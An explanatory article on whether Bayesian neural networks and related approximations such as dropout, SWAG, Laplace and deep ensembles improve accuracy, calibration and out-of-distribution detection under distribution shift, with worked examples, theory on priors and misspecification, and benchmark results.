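# Does Bayesian deep learning make neural networks robust to distribution shift?

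## Bayesian neural networks, distribution shift and what robustness means

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Ordinary training produces one value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over the weights, and it predicts by averaging the outputs of the many networks that this distribution makes plausible. Researchers in Bayesian deep learning, the field that builds such networks, often recommend them for distribution shift, which is any difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the data the network receives in use. Nearly every network in real use faces some shift, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a car drives into fog.

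The recommendation is hard to judge because "Bayesian" and "robust" each have several meanings. Nobody can compute the Bayesian average exactly for a network of useful size, so in practice "Bayesian" refers to a family of approximations that preserve quite different parts of the exact method. "Robust" can refer to at least four claims, any of which can be true while the others are false.

### The posterior, the model average and the MAP estimate

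Take a classifier with weights w. For an input x, say an image, the network outputs a probability p(y | x, w) for each possible label y. Before looking at any data the modeller chooses a prior p(w), a distribution over weight settings. The usual choice is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero, independent for each weight. The training set D consists of inputs with their labels, and the likelihood p(D | w) is the product of the probabilities that a network with weights w gives to those labels. Bayes' rule combines the two:

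p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / ∫ p(D | w′) p(w′) dw′

The left-hand side is the posterior. It is high for weight settings that fit the training data and that the prior also favours. To predict the label of a new input, one averages over it:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This is the Bayesian model average. Every weight setting contributes its own prediction, in proportion to its posterior probability.

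Ordinary training does something else with the same ingredients. It looks for the single setting with the highest posterior density, the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate:

w_MAP = argmax over w of [ log p(D | w) + log p(w) ]

The standard training loss for classifiers is the negative log-likelihood, and weight decay, the common penalty on large weights, is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021, *Laplace Redux*). Training a classifier with weight decay therefore means looking for a MAP estimate. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) argues that this is not Bayesian inference, because the prediction uses only one setting of the weights.

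Suppose that only three networks were plausible, with posterior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that they gave a scan probabilities of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.1 of being malignant. The MAP estimate uses only the first network and predicts 0.95. The model average is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 0.68. The two predictions differ because of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the right model and which more data could reduce. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates how this uncertainty would ideally behave, using a model that learns a sine curve from points between −π and π. Outside that range, the model's predictions go wrong and the predicted spread widens.

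### Approximations and what they cost

A modern network has millions of weights, and neither integral above has a closed form. Practitioners instead draw S weight settings from a distribution q(w) that resembles the posterior and average the S predictions. The methods differ in how they obtain q. A neural network's posterior has many separate peaks, or modes, and training runs from different random starts tend to end at different ones. Single-mode methods approximate the posterior around one trained solution, and multi-mode methods do so around several.

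Monte Carlo dropout is perhaps the easiest method to adopt. Dropout switches off random units of the network at every training step. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving it on at prediction time, running each input through the network several times and averaging the outputs. Training does not change, and the extra passes can run in parallel. But the averaged networks are all copies of one trained network with different units switched off, so the method approximates a single mode of the posterior.

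Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) made the mean-field version practical in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. This version gives each weight its own independent Gaussian, so it ignores all dependence between weights. It also doubles the number of parameters, because training must learn a mean and a variance for each weight. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) calls the mean-field assumption too restrictive for a reliable approximation and adds that variational methods tend to settle on one mode.

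The Laplace approximation takes a trained network and places a Gaussian at its MAP estimate. The Gaussian is narrower in directions where the loss curves more steeply. The full matrix of curvatures grows with the square of the number of weights, so the last-layer version applies the approximation only to the final layer and keeps the earlier weights fixed. Daxberger and colleagues measured negligible overhead in training and prediction, but q then contains no uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers extract.

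Maddox and colleagues' SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) also begins from a trained network. It continues training at a constant, fairly high learning rate, records the weights along the way, and fits a Gaussian to them. The Gaussian captures the main directions of variation around one mode, including some dependence between weights, and requires storing at most a few dozen extra copies of the network. Daxberger and colleagues found that prediction with the recommended 30 samples took more than ten times as long as with a single network.

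Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) samples weight settings during training by adding random noise to each training step. Welling and Teh (2011) showed in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* that, with the right amount of noise and a shrinking step size, the successive weight settings converge to samples from the true posterior. Real runs stop well short of that limit, and the nonzero step size and small batches of data bias the samples. The result is a set of sampled weight settings along one training path, or along several if training is repeated.

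A deep ensemble is simpler than any of these. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several networks separately from different random starts and averaged their predictions. In the notation of Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, q then consists of K equal point masses, one at each of K MAP estimates. It covers several modes but does not capture the shape of the posterior around them. Training, storage and prediction all require K times the resources of a single network, with K typically between five and ten. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offered the method as a non-Bayesian alternative, and whether it counts as Bayesian is still disputed. One can also ensemble single-mode approximations, as MultiSWAG does with SWAG solutions.

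Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the reference for judging the other methods. It simulates a particle sliding over the landscape that the posterior defines, then accepts or rejects the particle's end point by a rule that keeps the samples faithful to the posterior. If it runs for long enough, it samples from the exact posterior, including every mode and its shape, but running it for that long is difficult. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using 512 specialised processors. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step required a computation over the whole training set. The full run equalled more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with a few hundred for ordinary training on CIFAR-10. They presented HMC as a measuring tool, explicitly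 not as a method for applications.

### Kinds of shift

Most of the theory concerns covariate shift. Write the joint distribution of inputs and labels as the distribution of inputs times the distribution of labels given the input. Under covariate shift only the first factor changes:

p_train(x, y) = p_train(x) p(y | x)

p_test(x, y) = p_test(x) p(y | x)

Under covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, or new ones appear, but the correct label for any given input stays the same. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) use this definition in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* and study three forms of shift that behave rather differently.

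Corrupted inputs come from the same source as the training data but have been degraded in some generic way, such as by noise, blur or fog. The CIFAR-10-C benchmark applies such corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test photographs at five levels of intensity. The labels are unchanged, and a person can usually still tell from the image what the label should be.

Data can also shift to a new domain without being damaged. The classes stay the same, but the background, style and equipment change. For example, a network trained on the handwritten digits in MNIST may be tested on photographed house numbers, or one trained to classify land use from satellite images of some regions and years may be tested on images from others.

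With spurious correlations, by contrast, a feature that predicted the label in training stops doing so at test time. In the Shift-MNIST dataset, ten pixels of each training image encode the correct digit perfectly. A network can classify every training image correctly from those pixels while learning little about the shapes of digits. The test images lack this code but still look ordinary.

The definition does not cover inputs that belong to no known class. A classifier of animals and vehicles, for example, has no correct label for a picture of a house number, so no prediction can be accurate. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats such inputs separately from shifted inputs that still have a correct label. Researchers call both kinds "out-of-distribution" (OOD), which causes a lot of confusion.

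Real-world distribution shifts are rarely of a single type. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise sleep stages in recordings from ordinary laboratory mice, then tested them on narcoleptic mice, mice from other laboratories and rats. The recording equipment, choice of signals and scoring protocol could also differ between cohorts. Rodent sleep scoring has no universally accepted conventions, so scorers in another laboratory might label the same signal differently. If they would, p(y | x) has changed as well as p(x), and the shift is not strictly covariate shift.

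### Four claims in one word

People who call a method robust to shift may mean that its accuracy falls little as the data move away from the training distribution. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the label with the highest predicted probability is correct.

They may mean instead that confidence stays calibrated, so that stated confidence still agrees with the share of predictions that prove correct. Accuracy is then free to fall, provided that confidence falls with it. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the number of predictions:

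ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 70 are correct. The gap is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.2, and if there are no other predictions, that is the expected calibration error (ECE). If the network makes another 100 predictions at 60% confidence and 60 are correct, the ECE falls to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1, though the first 100 are just as overconfident as before. The absolute value also hides the direction of the error. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) report a signed version that omits the absolute value. For the first 100 predictions it gives −0.2, where the minus sign indicates overconfidence.

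A useless classifier can have a low ECE. If two classes are equally common, a classifier that gives each a probability of 50% for every input has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also report two scores that reward both accuracy and calibration. The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and higher is better. (Many papers flip the sign and report it as a loss.) The Brier score is the squared difference between each label's predicted probability and its true value (1 for the correct label and 0 for the others), averaged over labels and inputs, and lower is better. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score.

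Suppose the 100 predictions above, made at 90% confidence with 70 correct, were for a two-class problem. Their Brier score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Predicting with 70% confidence would have scored 0.21, and a constant 50% would have scored 0.25, so by this measure overconfidence has made the network no better than a constant 50%. By log-likelihood the network does worse than the constant 50%, scoring about −0.76 against −0.69, while 70% confidence would have scored −0.61. Ovadia and colleagues note that log-likelihood can put too much weight on very small probabilities and that the Brier score is insensitive to rare events.

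A third claim is that the system detects foreign inputs. Testing this requires a measure of each prediction's uncertainty, commonly its entropy, which is lowest when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally probable. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn foreign input has higher uncertainty than a randomly drawn familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC does not depend on the correct class labels, so it can be used for inputs that belong to none of the known classes.

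The final claim is that uncertain cases can usefully be referred. In selective prediction, the system answers only when confident and passes the remaining cases to a human or a fallback. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, risk is the error rate among those, and the risk-coverage curve plots one against the other as the confidence threshold changes. Suppose a network makes 20 errors in 100 cases. If the 20 least confident cases contain 15 of the errors, referring them leaves 5 errors in 80 cases, and the risk drops from 20% to about 6%. If they contain only 4, 16 errors remain in 80 cases and the risk stays at 20%. The area under the curve summarises the risk across coverage levels in one number, where lower is better. It depends on how well confidence orders the cases, but also on accuracy, since a network with fewer errors has a lower risk at full coverage.

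### Where the claims come apart

Detection and referral sound like nearly the same service, and the sleep-scoring results of Sørensen and colleagues show that they are not. On one of their two network designs, these were the figures for four methods on the shifted cohorts:

| Method | AUROC for foreign recordings (higher is better) | Area under risk-coverage curve (lower is better) | Log-likelihood (higher is better) |
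|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.75 | 0.055 | −0.423 |
| MAP with temperature scaling | 0.77 | 0.055 | −0.396 |
| MultiSWA | 0.85 | 0.055 | −0.382 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.81 | 0.036 | −0.347 |

MultiSWA, an ensemble of networks each with weights averaged along its training path, was clearly the best of the four at telling foreign recordings from familiar ones, but it did no better than a single network at referral. The deep ensemble was somewhat worse than MultiSWA at detecting foreign recordings and much better at referral.

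A likely reason is that detection improves if uncertainty rises on all foreign recordings, including those the network classifies correctly. The risk-coverage curve here compares cases within the foreign cohorts, so a uniform rise does not change it. To improve the curve, uncertainty has to be higher on the mistakes than on the correct answers. Temperature scaling, which rescales a network's raw outputs by one fitted number, is a smaller example. It improved the log-likelihood but did not change the referral figure.

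Somnotate, an older sleep-scoring program in the same study, doesn't use Bayesian averaging over networks. Its AUROC of 0.86 was higher than that of every Bayesian variant in the comparison, but it had the worst log-likelihood on the shifted cohorts (−0.863) and the lowest score on the study's main measure of classification performance.

Performance on unshifted data does not reliably predict performance under shift. When Ovadia and colleagues rotated and translated MNIST digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy of all their methods on the unshifted test set, but by far the best Brier score once the shift was large.

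The kind of shift also limits which claims make sense. All four apply to blurred photographs or a new hospital's scans. A system that only became unsure about every blurred image would be calibrated at best, even though a person could still name the object. For inputs of no known class, only detection and referral apply. Spurious correlations are probably the hardest case for detection and referral, because the input can look familiar even when the correlation the network relies on no longer holds.

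In the experiments of Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, HMC was better than deep ensembles at separating CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.85. On corrupted photographs, however, its accuracy could fall below that of a single conventionally trained network. These results give a reason to prefer HMC to an ensemble for flagging foreign images, but not for classifying noisy ones.

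## The argument that averaging over models protects against shift

The rationale for Bayesian averaging under shift is simple. If the training data leave open which network is right, a prediction should take account of all the candidates, especially on inputs where they differ. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, make the case at length, and Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, gives a short version. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper with 25 authors, recommend Bayesian methods for inputs outside the training distribution, where a network could signal low confidence and leave the decision to a human expert. The argument has five premises:

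1. Many different networks fit the training data about equally well.
2. The posterior spreads its probability over them.
3. These networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs.
4. Their average is therefore less confident where a single network errs, and often more accurate.
5. Affordable approximations of the posterior keep this property.

Only experiments with particular approximations can settle the last premise. The other four premises are about the exact posterior, so we can learn a good deal about them from theory.

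### Do equally good networks disagree?

There is strong evidence that many different networks can fit the same training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, examined networks for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They varied choices that ought not to matter, such as the random seed, while keeping performance on ordinary test data the same. The resulting networks behaved differently from one another on stress tests, which use shifted or deliberately modified inputs.

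However, two weight settings with equal test performance can have very different posterior densities. Bayes' rule multiplies the ratio of their prior densities by the ratio of their likelihoods on the training labels, and small differences in fit add up. With 50,000 training images, an average advantage of 0.001 in log-likelihood per image multiplies the ratio by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. Wilson and Izmailov's case for a spread-out posterior therefore relies on volume as well as fit. They argue that broad regions of weight space fit the data well, contain varied solutions, and dominate the average because they are so large.

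The averaged models also have to compute different functions. Renumbering a network's hidden units, along with their weights, gives a different weight setting that computes exactly the same function. Wilson and Izmailov acknowledge that such duplicates add almost nothing to an average.

Sometimes all the networks that fit the training data well share a fault. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect information that the photograph otherwise lacks, so any network that predicts as well as possible on such data would have to use them. In a clinic where nobody has marked the lesions yet, these networks would tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging them would not reveal the problem.

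### What averaging does to a prediction

Averaging does reduce confidence in one precise sense. The highest probability in an averaged prediction is at most the average of the members' highest probabilities, and it is lower if the members favour different labels. A similar result holds for the log-likelihood. For any input x with correct label y, Jensen's inequality gives

log ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw ≥ ∫ log p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

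The left side is the score of the model average, and the right side is the average score of its members. The inequality holds for each input separately, so it holds under any shift. Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, proved a stronger version in which the expected gain is at least a variance term. This term measures how much the members differ in the probability they give to the correct label, and it is zero if they all agree.

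Neither result implies that the average beats the MAP estimate. In the earlier example of three networks judging a scan, the MAP estimate gave a probability of malignancy of 0.95 and the average gave 0.675. If the scan is malignant, the average has a log score of −0.39, which is better than the members' mean score of −0.64 but worse than the MAP estimate's −0.05. If it is benign, the average scores −1.12 and the MAP estimate −3.00. On cases like this one, averaging scores better overall if the MAP estimate is wrong more than about 15% of the time. Its predicted chance of error is 5%, so averaging helps only if the MAP estimate is badly overconfident.

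How much averaging improves accuracy depends on whether the networks make errors on the same inputs. Suppose three equally weighted networks are each confidently wrong on a different tenth of the inputs. Their average is right everywhere, because the two correct networks outweigh the wrong one. If all three are wrong on the same tenth, averaging doesn't help. Wilson and Izmailov reasonably expect better accuracy from averaging good networks that sometimes disagree, but a shift can make them wrong on the same inputs.

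### The Bayesian guarantee and its conditions

Bayesian theory does offer something stronger, but only under conditions that are hard to meet. If the likelihood includes the inputs, each training example contributes p(x) p(y | x, w). Because p(x) does not depend on the weights, it cancels from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule, leaving the posterior unchanged.

Now suppose that the true weights are a random draw from the prior, and that the labels come from the network with those weights. Given the training data, the label of a new input x then has probability p(y | x, D), which is exactly the Bayesian model average. A forecaster who reports some other distribution q(y) gets an expected log score of

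∑ p(y | x, D) log q(y), summed over the labels y

and this is highest when q(y) equals p(y | x, D). The result applies to every input separately, including inputs that never occurred in training. Covariate shift only changes how often each input turns up, so it requires no correction. Without these assumptions a correction can help. Izmailov and colleagues mention one classical remedy, which reweights the training examples according to their density in the test distribution.

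The guarantee has four conditions. Some weight setting must give the true relation between input and label on both the training and test inputs. The prior must match how often different relations occur. The relation must stay the same after the shift, and the average over models must be exact. Even then, the guarantee is only that no other method does better on average across the tasks the prior describes. The predictions may still be poor, and another method may do better on a particular task.

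Even with a correct model, the exact posterior may not give the best predictions if the prior is wrong. In the blog post *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?*, Yao fitted a linear regression of the correct form, with 20 coefficients, to 100 data points. Over many repetitions, a variational approximation had a better log-likelihood on new data than the exact posterior. That should not happen if the true coefficients follow the prior, so the simulated ones presumably did not. In a postscript, the statistician Andrew Gelman agrees that the full posterior is right if the model is correct, but says that the model is never correct.

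### Why the usual prior does not meet the conditions

Modellers choose the usual Gaussian prior over weights for convenience, and hardly anyone believes that it describes how often different relations occur in the world. It would also be hard to improve the prior one weight at a time. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, a 2024 thesis, points out that the separate effects of individual weights have no interpretation, which rules out informative priors on them. *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (2018) says that high uncertainty on unfamiliar examples is difficult to express in a prior over weights.

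Wilson and Izmailov agree that a prior over weights means nothing by itself. Together with the architecture, it implies a prior over functions, and they consider that prior reasonable for images. In one result they cite, passing CIFAR-10 photographs through a convolutional network with random weights raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 54% to 71%. They also found that networks sampled from the prior gave more strongly correlated outputs for images of the same digit than for images of different digits.

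This is good evidence that the prior favours sensible functions on ordinary images. But it doesn't show that the prior gives the right weights to two explanations that fit the training data equally well, which is what matters under shift. Enough data will usually correct a poor prior on familiar inputs, but it can't change the relative weights of explanations that fit it equally well.

### An example with shape and colour

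Suppose a classifier has to tell circles from squares, and in training every circle has a red background and every square a blue one. It considers only two hypotheses, "use shape", which gives 99% probability to the label that matches the shape, and "use colour", which gives 99% to the label that goes with the background. Both give every training label 99%, so after n images each has likelihood 0.99ⁿ. The likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule, and the posterior equals the prior however large n is. Izmailov and colleagues prove that something similar happens to certain weights in real networks.

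The classifier now receives a circle on a blue background, and the correct label is "circle". If the prior probability of "use shape" is s, the model average gives "circle" a probability of 0.99s + 0.01(1 − s). The MAP estimate uses only the more probable hypothesis.

| Prior for shape / colour | Average: probability of "circle" | Average: log score | MAP: probability of "circle" | MAP: log score |
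|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.99 or 0.01 (a tie) | −0.01 or −4.61 |
| 90/10 | 0.892 | −0.11 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 10/90 | 0.108 | −2.23 | 0.01 | −4.61 |

With the 50/50 prior, averaging works as its advocates hope. The averaged prediction is uncertain, so a system that refers uncertain cases to a human would refer this one. The MAP estimate assigns 99% probability to one label, and which label that is depends on how the tie is broken.

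With the 10/90 prior, the average gives "square" a probability of 89%. A system that refers every case below 80% confidence would classify this case itself and get it wrong. The average still scores better than the MAP estimate, which makes the same error with more confidence. With the 90/10 prior, both are right, but the MAP estimate scores better because the average gives some probability to a false hypothesis.

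The Bayesian guarantee holds here, but only on average across many tasks. If colour were the right cue in nine out of ten such tasks, the model average under the 10/90 prior would have an expected log score of −0.34 on conflicting inputs, compared with −0.51 for the MAP estimate. Most people would reject 10/90 as a prior for recognising objects, but in a neural network nobody chooses this ratio directly. It follows from the architecture and the prior over weights, and the modeller may never find out what it is.

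With real networks, the MAP estimate can even be right when the average is wrong, because it is the point of highest density, however little total probability lies around it. Suppose the networks using shape form a tall, narrow peak with 10% of the posterior probability, while those using colour form a low, broad one with 90%. The MAP estimate is then a shape network and gives "circle" 99%, while the average gives "square" 89%. Wilson and Izmailov argue that the solutions with the most total posterior probability are the ones that generalise well. That may be true on data like the training set, but nothing in this training set favours shape over colour.

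Shift-MNIST, with its ten code pixels, offers a similar choice to real networks. Izmailov and colleagues compared three methods on it, using HMC for the Bayesian average:

| Method | Fully connected: accuracy | Fully connected: log-likelihood | Convolutional: accuracy | Convolutional: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 88.7% | −0.53 | 48.6% | −2.21 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.7% | −0.53 | 73.0% | −1.04 |
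| Bayesian average (Gaussian prior) | 90.8% | −0.60 | 64.3% | −1.33 |

The Bayesian average was more accurate than the MAP estimate with both architectures, so averaging offered some protection against the false cue. On the fully connected network, however, the Bayesian average had the worst log-likelihood of the three. The architecture mattered more than the averaging. For the MAP estimate, changing from the convolutional to the fully connected network raised accuracy by 40 percentage points, while Bayesian averaging added about 16 points on one network and 2 on the other.

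### The prior over functions and uncertainty away from the data

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) considers a case where the data can separate the hypotheses, unlike in the shape-and-colour example. Suppose only two functions are possible, g and h, which differ at every input, and data from a limited region show that g is correct. The posterior then puts all its probability on g, so epistemic uncertainty disappears everywhere, even far from the data. For uncertainty to rise away from the data, the prior has to include many functions that agree on the data but differ elsewhere.

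Because p(x) cancels in Bayes' rule, covariate shift needs no correction, but the posterior also contains no model of which inputs are familiar. Any link between uncertainty and unfamiliarity has to come from the prior over functions.

D'Angelo and Henning show how this works with Gaussian processes, which put a prior directly on functions and allow exact inference in regression. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. A common choice, the RBF kernel, depends only on the distance between them:

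k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

After a single training point x₁ with noise variance σ², the remaining variance of the function at x is

k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²)

With ℓ = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the variance is 0.01 at the training point, 0.64 one unit away and almost 1, the prior value, three units away. Uncertainty therefore starts high everywhere and training lowers it only near the data, which is what detecting unfamiliar inputs requires. With a periodic kernel, however, k(x, x₁) returns to 1 and the variance to 0.01 at every whole number of periods from the training point, even a thousand periods away.

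As its hidden layers become infinitely wide, a neural network with independent, suitably scaled random weights becomes a Gaussian process, and its activation function (the nonlinear step applied at each unit) determines the kernel. For ReLU, a common activation that sets negative values to zero, the prior variance changes from input to input. D'Angelo and Henning also found no clear relation between the ReLU kernel and distance, and in their two-dimensional test the uncertainty did not follow the data well. A cosine activation gave a kernel close to RBF, with uncertainty that rose around the data. Finite networks sampled with HMC showed much the same patterns, so the approximation probably did not cause them.

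They also trained the infinite-width ReLU model on pairs of MNIST digits. The most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain test picture of clothing. The two ranges therefore overlap, but comparing only these extremes doesn't show how often a detector would fail.

A prior that improves predictions can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. On data from a periodic function, D'Angelo and Henning got a mean squared error of 0.014 on held-out points with the periodic kernel and 0.029 with RBF, although the spreads overlapped. The periodic model's uncertainty stayed low far from the data. If the function is periodic everywhere, that low uncertainty is justified and the predictions will be good. The low uncertainty is then a problem only for someone who wants to use it to tell which inputs are unfamiliar. This is a conflict between two of the meanings of robustness,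 staying accurate under shift and detecting the shift.

One response is to specify the prior over functions directly. Methods that do this need a set of inputs on which to enforce the prior, and D'Angelo and Henning compare choosing that set to training on out-of-distribution data. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) supports this comparison. Its method was much better than the alternatives at detecting out-of-distribution images when it enforced the prior on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, but the results depended heavily on the choice of inputs. The noise-contrastive method needs no second dataset because it adds noise to the training inputs and encourages high uncertainty on the noisy versions. It relies on the hypothesis that this uncertainty will extend to inputs further from the training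 data.

Bayesian detection can still work well. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained on at most 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, and their Bayesian detection scores outperformed the corresponding non-Bayesian ones. One would expect the posterior to stay broad with so little training data. The result is compatible with D'Angelo and Henning's argument that Bayesian inference does not by itself guarantee good detection, so success with one prior and one kind of image need not carry over to another.

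### When no network is right

The guarantee also fails if no weight setting gives the true relation (misspecification). Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, gives an example in which points in a plane belong to class "o" if they lie inside at least two of three overlapping circles. Each of the three hypotheses equates the class with one circle. An equal vote of the hypotheses classifies every point correctly. Bayesian averaging begins near that vote, but as data accumulate it shifts its weight to whichever circle fits slightly better, and its accuracy falls. Minka calls the method "soft model selection" because it assumes that exactly one hypothesis produced all the data, and it spreads weight over several only while there is too little data to identify that one.

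Masegosa generalised the point. With enough data, the posterior concentrates on the single model closest to the truth. This is optimal if that model is exactly right, but otherwise a mixture of models may predict better, and the posterior does not converge to it. In one illustration, the data are noisier than a linear model allows. The Bayesian posterior concentrates on the best single line, and its predictions are too narrow. Masegosa's alternative rewards disagreement among the models being averaged, so it keeps a range of lines and reproduces the extra noise. It also generally improved predictions with small neural networks, although none of the variational versions beat the MAP estimate at classifying CIFAR-10. These results concern test data from the training distribution, so Bayesian averaging can be suboptimal even without a shift.

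Papamarkou and colleagues argue that model averaging softens the effects of misspecification. They mean averaging over model structures as well as weights, which widens the range of hypotheses, but Minka's objection still applies if none of the structures is right. Wilson and Izmailov concede that averaging can get worse with more data when the truth is a combination of hypotheses. They answer that modern networks can represent so many functions that concentrating on one is often desirable. This is plausible for familiar inputs, but under shift the chosen function also has to be right where there were no data, and flexibility alone cannot ensure that.

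Misspecification of this kind makes the posterior narrow too far, onto a wrong model. Izmailov and colleagues attribute the failures they found under covariate shift to the opposite problem, a posterior that had not narrowed enough to exclude bad solutions. Their network family contained a reasonable solution, since the MAP estimate performed reasonably well under the shift.

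## What benchmarks of approximate methods found

The fifth premise of the argument for averaging is that approximations of the posterior that are practical to compute keep its benefits. Researchers test this by training networks with several methods on the same data and comparing their accuracy and calibration on shifted data. Much of the evidence behind the methods' popularity comes from two large comparisons, from 2019 and 2023. In both, averaging several separately trained networks usually helped, while single-mode approximations gave much less consistent results.

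### Distorted photographs, newsgroups and advertisements

Ovadia and colleagues compared an ordinary single network with four Bayesian approximations, temperature scaling, and deep ensembles of ten networks. The Bayesian approximations were Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, and a version of each that treats only the last layer as uncertain. For images, they trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then applied 16 kinds of distortion to the test photographs, each at five intensities.

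The table summarises the results over the 80 distortions. The upper quartile of calibration error (ECE) is the value that a quarter of the distortions exceeded. The Brier scores sum the squared differences over the labels instead of averaging them, so they can be as high as 2.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median ECE | CIFAR-10: upper-quartile ECE | CIFAR-10: median Brier | ImageNet: median ECE | ImageNet: upper-quartile ECE | ImageNet: median Brier |
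|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | 0.363 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.431 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.766 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |

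Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the distortions became stronger. Deep ensembles performed best under distortion. On ImageNet, their upper-quartile calibration error was about a third of the single network's. Dropout also matched confidence to accuracy more closely than the single network did there, but its Brier score, which measures the overall quality of the predicted probabilities, was worse. Treating only the last layer as uncertain, the option that needs the least computation, brought almost no improvement.

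An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, so its advantage might come from size alone. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single network and in the dropout network on CIFAR-10. The larger networks did no better under medium or heavy distortion. Doubling the filters only roughly quadruples the weights, so these networks were still smaller than the ensemble, but the test gave no evidence that size explains the ensemble's advantage. Ensembles of five already had most of the benefit.

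Temperature scaling worked for mild distortions but failed for heavy ones. The method divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, T, which Ovadia and colleagues fitted on held-out data from the training distribution. Suppose the raw outputs for two labels differ by 4, which gives 98% confidence, but the network is right on only 88% of such inputs. Setting T to 2 halves the difference and lowers the confidence to 88%. If blur then reduces the accuracy on such inputs to 60%, T is still 2 and the confidence is still 88%. On CIFAR-10, the lower quartile of calibration error was smaller for temperature scaling than for ensembles (0.022 against 0.031), but the upper quartile was much larger.

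Temperature scaling did well on a different measure, giving the highest entropy of all the methods when the CIFAR-10 networks received images of house numbers. High entropy is desirable on images unlike the training data, but it helps detect them only if entropy is lower on familiar images.

For text, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on ten of the twenty topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and treated posts on the other ten as shifted. These posts have no correct label among the first ten topics, so the experiment tests whether networks detect unfamiliar topics. Only ensembles were consistently less certain about the new topics. Ensembles also did best on a genetic task, in which networks trained to classify sequences from ten classes of bacteria also received sequences from 60 other classes. Even so, fewer than 65% of the predictions the ensemble made with at least 90% confidence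 were correct.

The advertising data had 37 million examples, and the task was to predict whether a user would click. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones. Ensembles had the best Brier score until that share passed 60%, when dropout overtook them. Temperature scaling did slightly worse than no correction.

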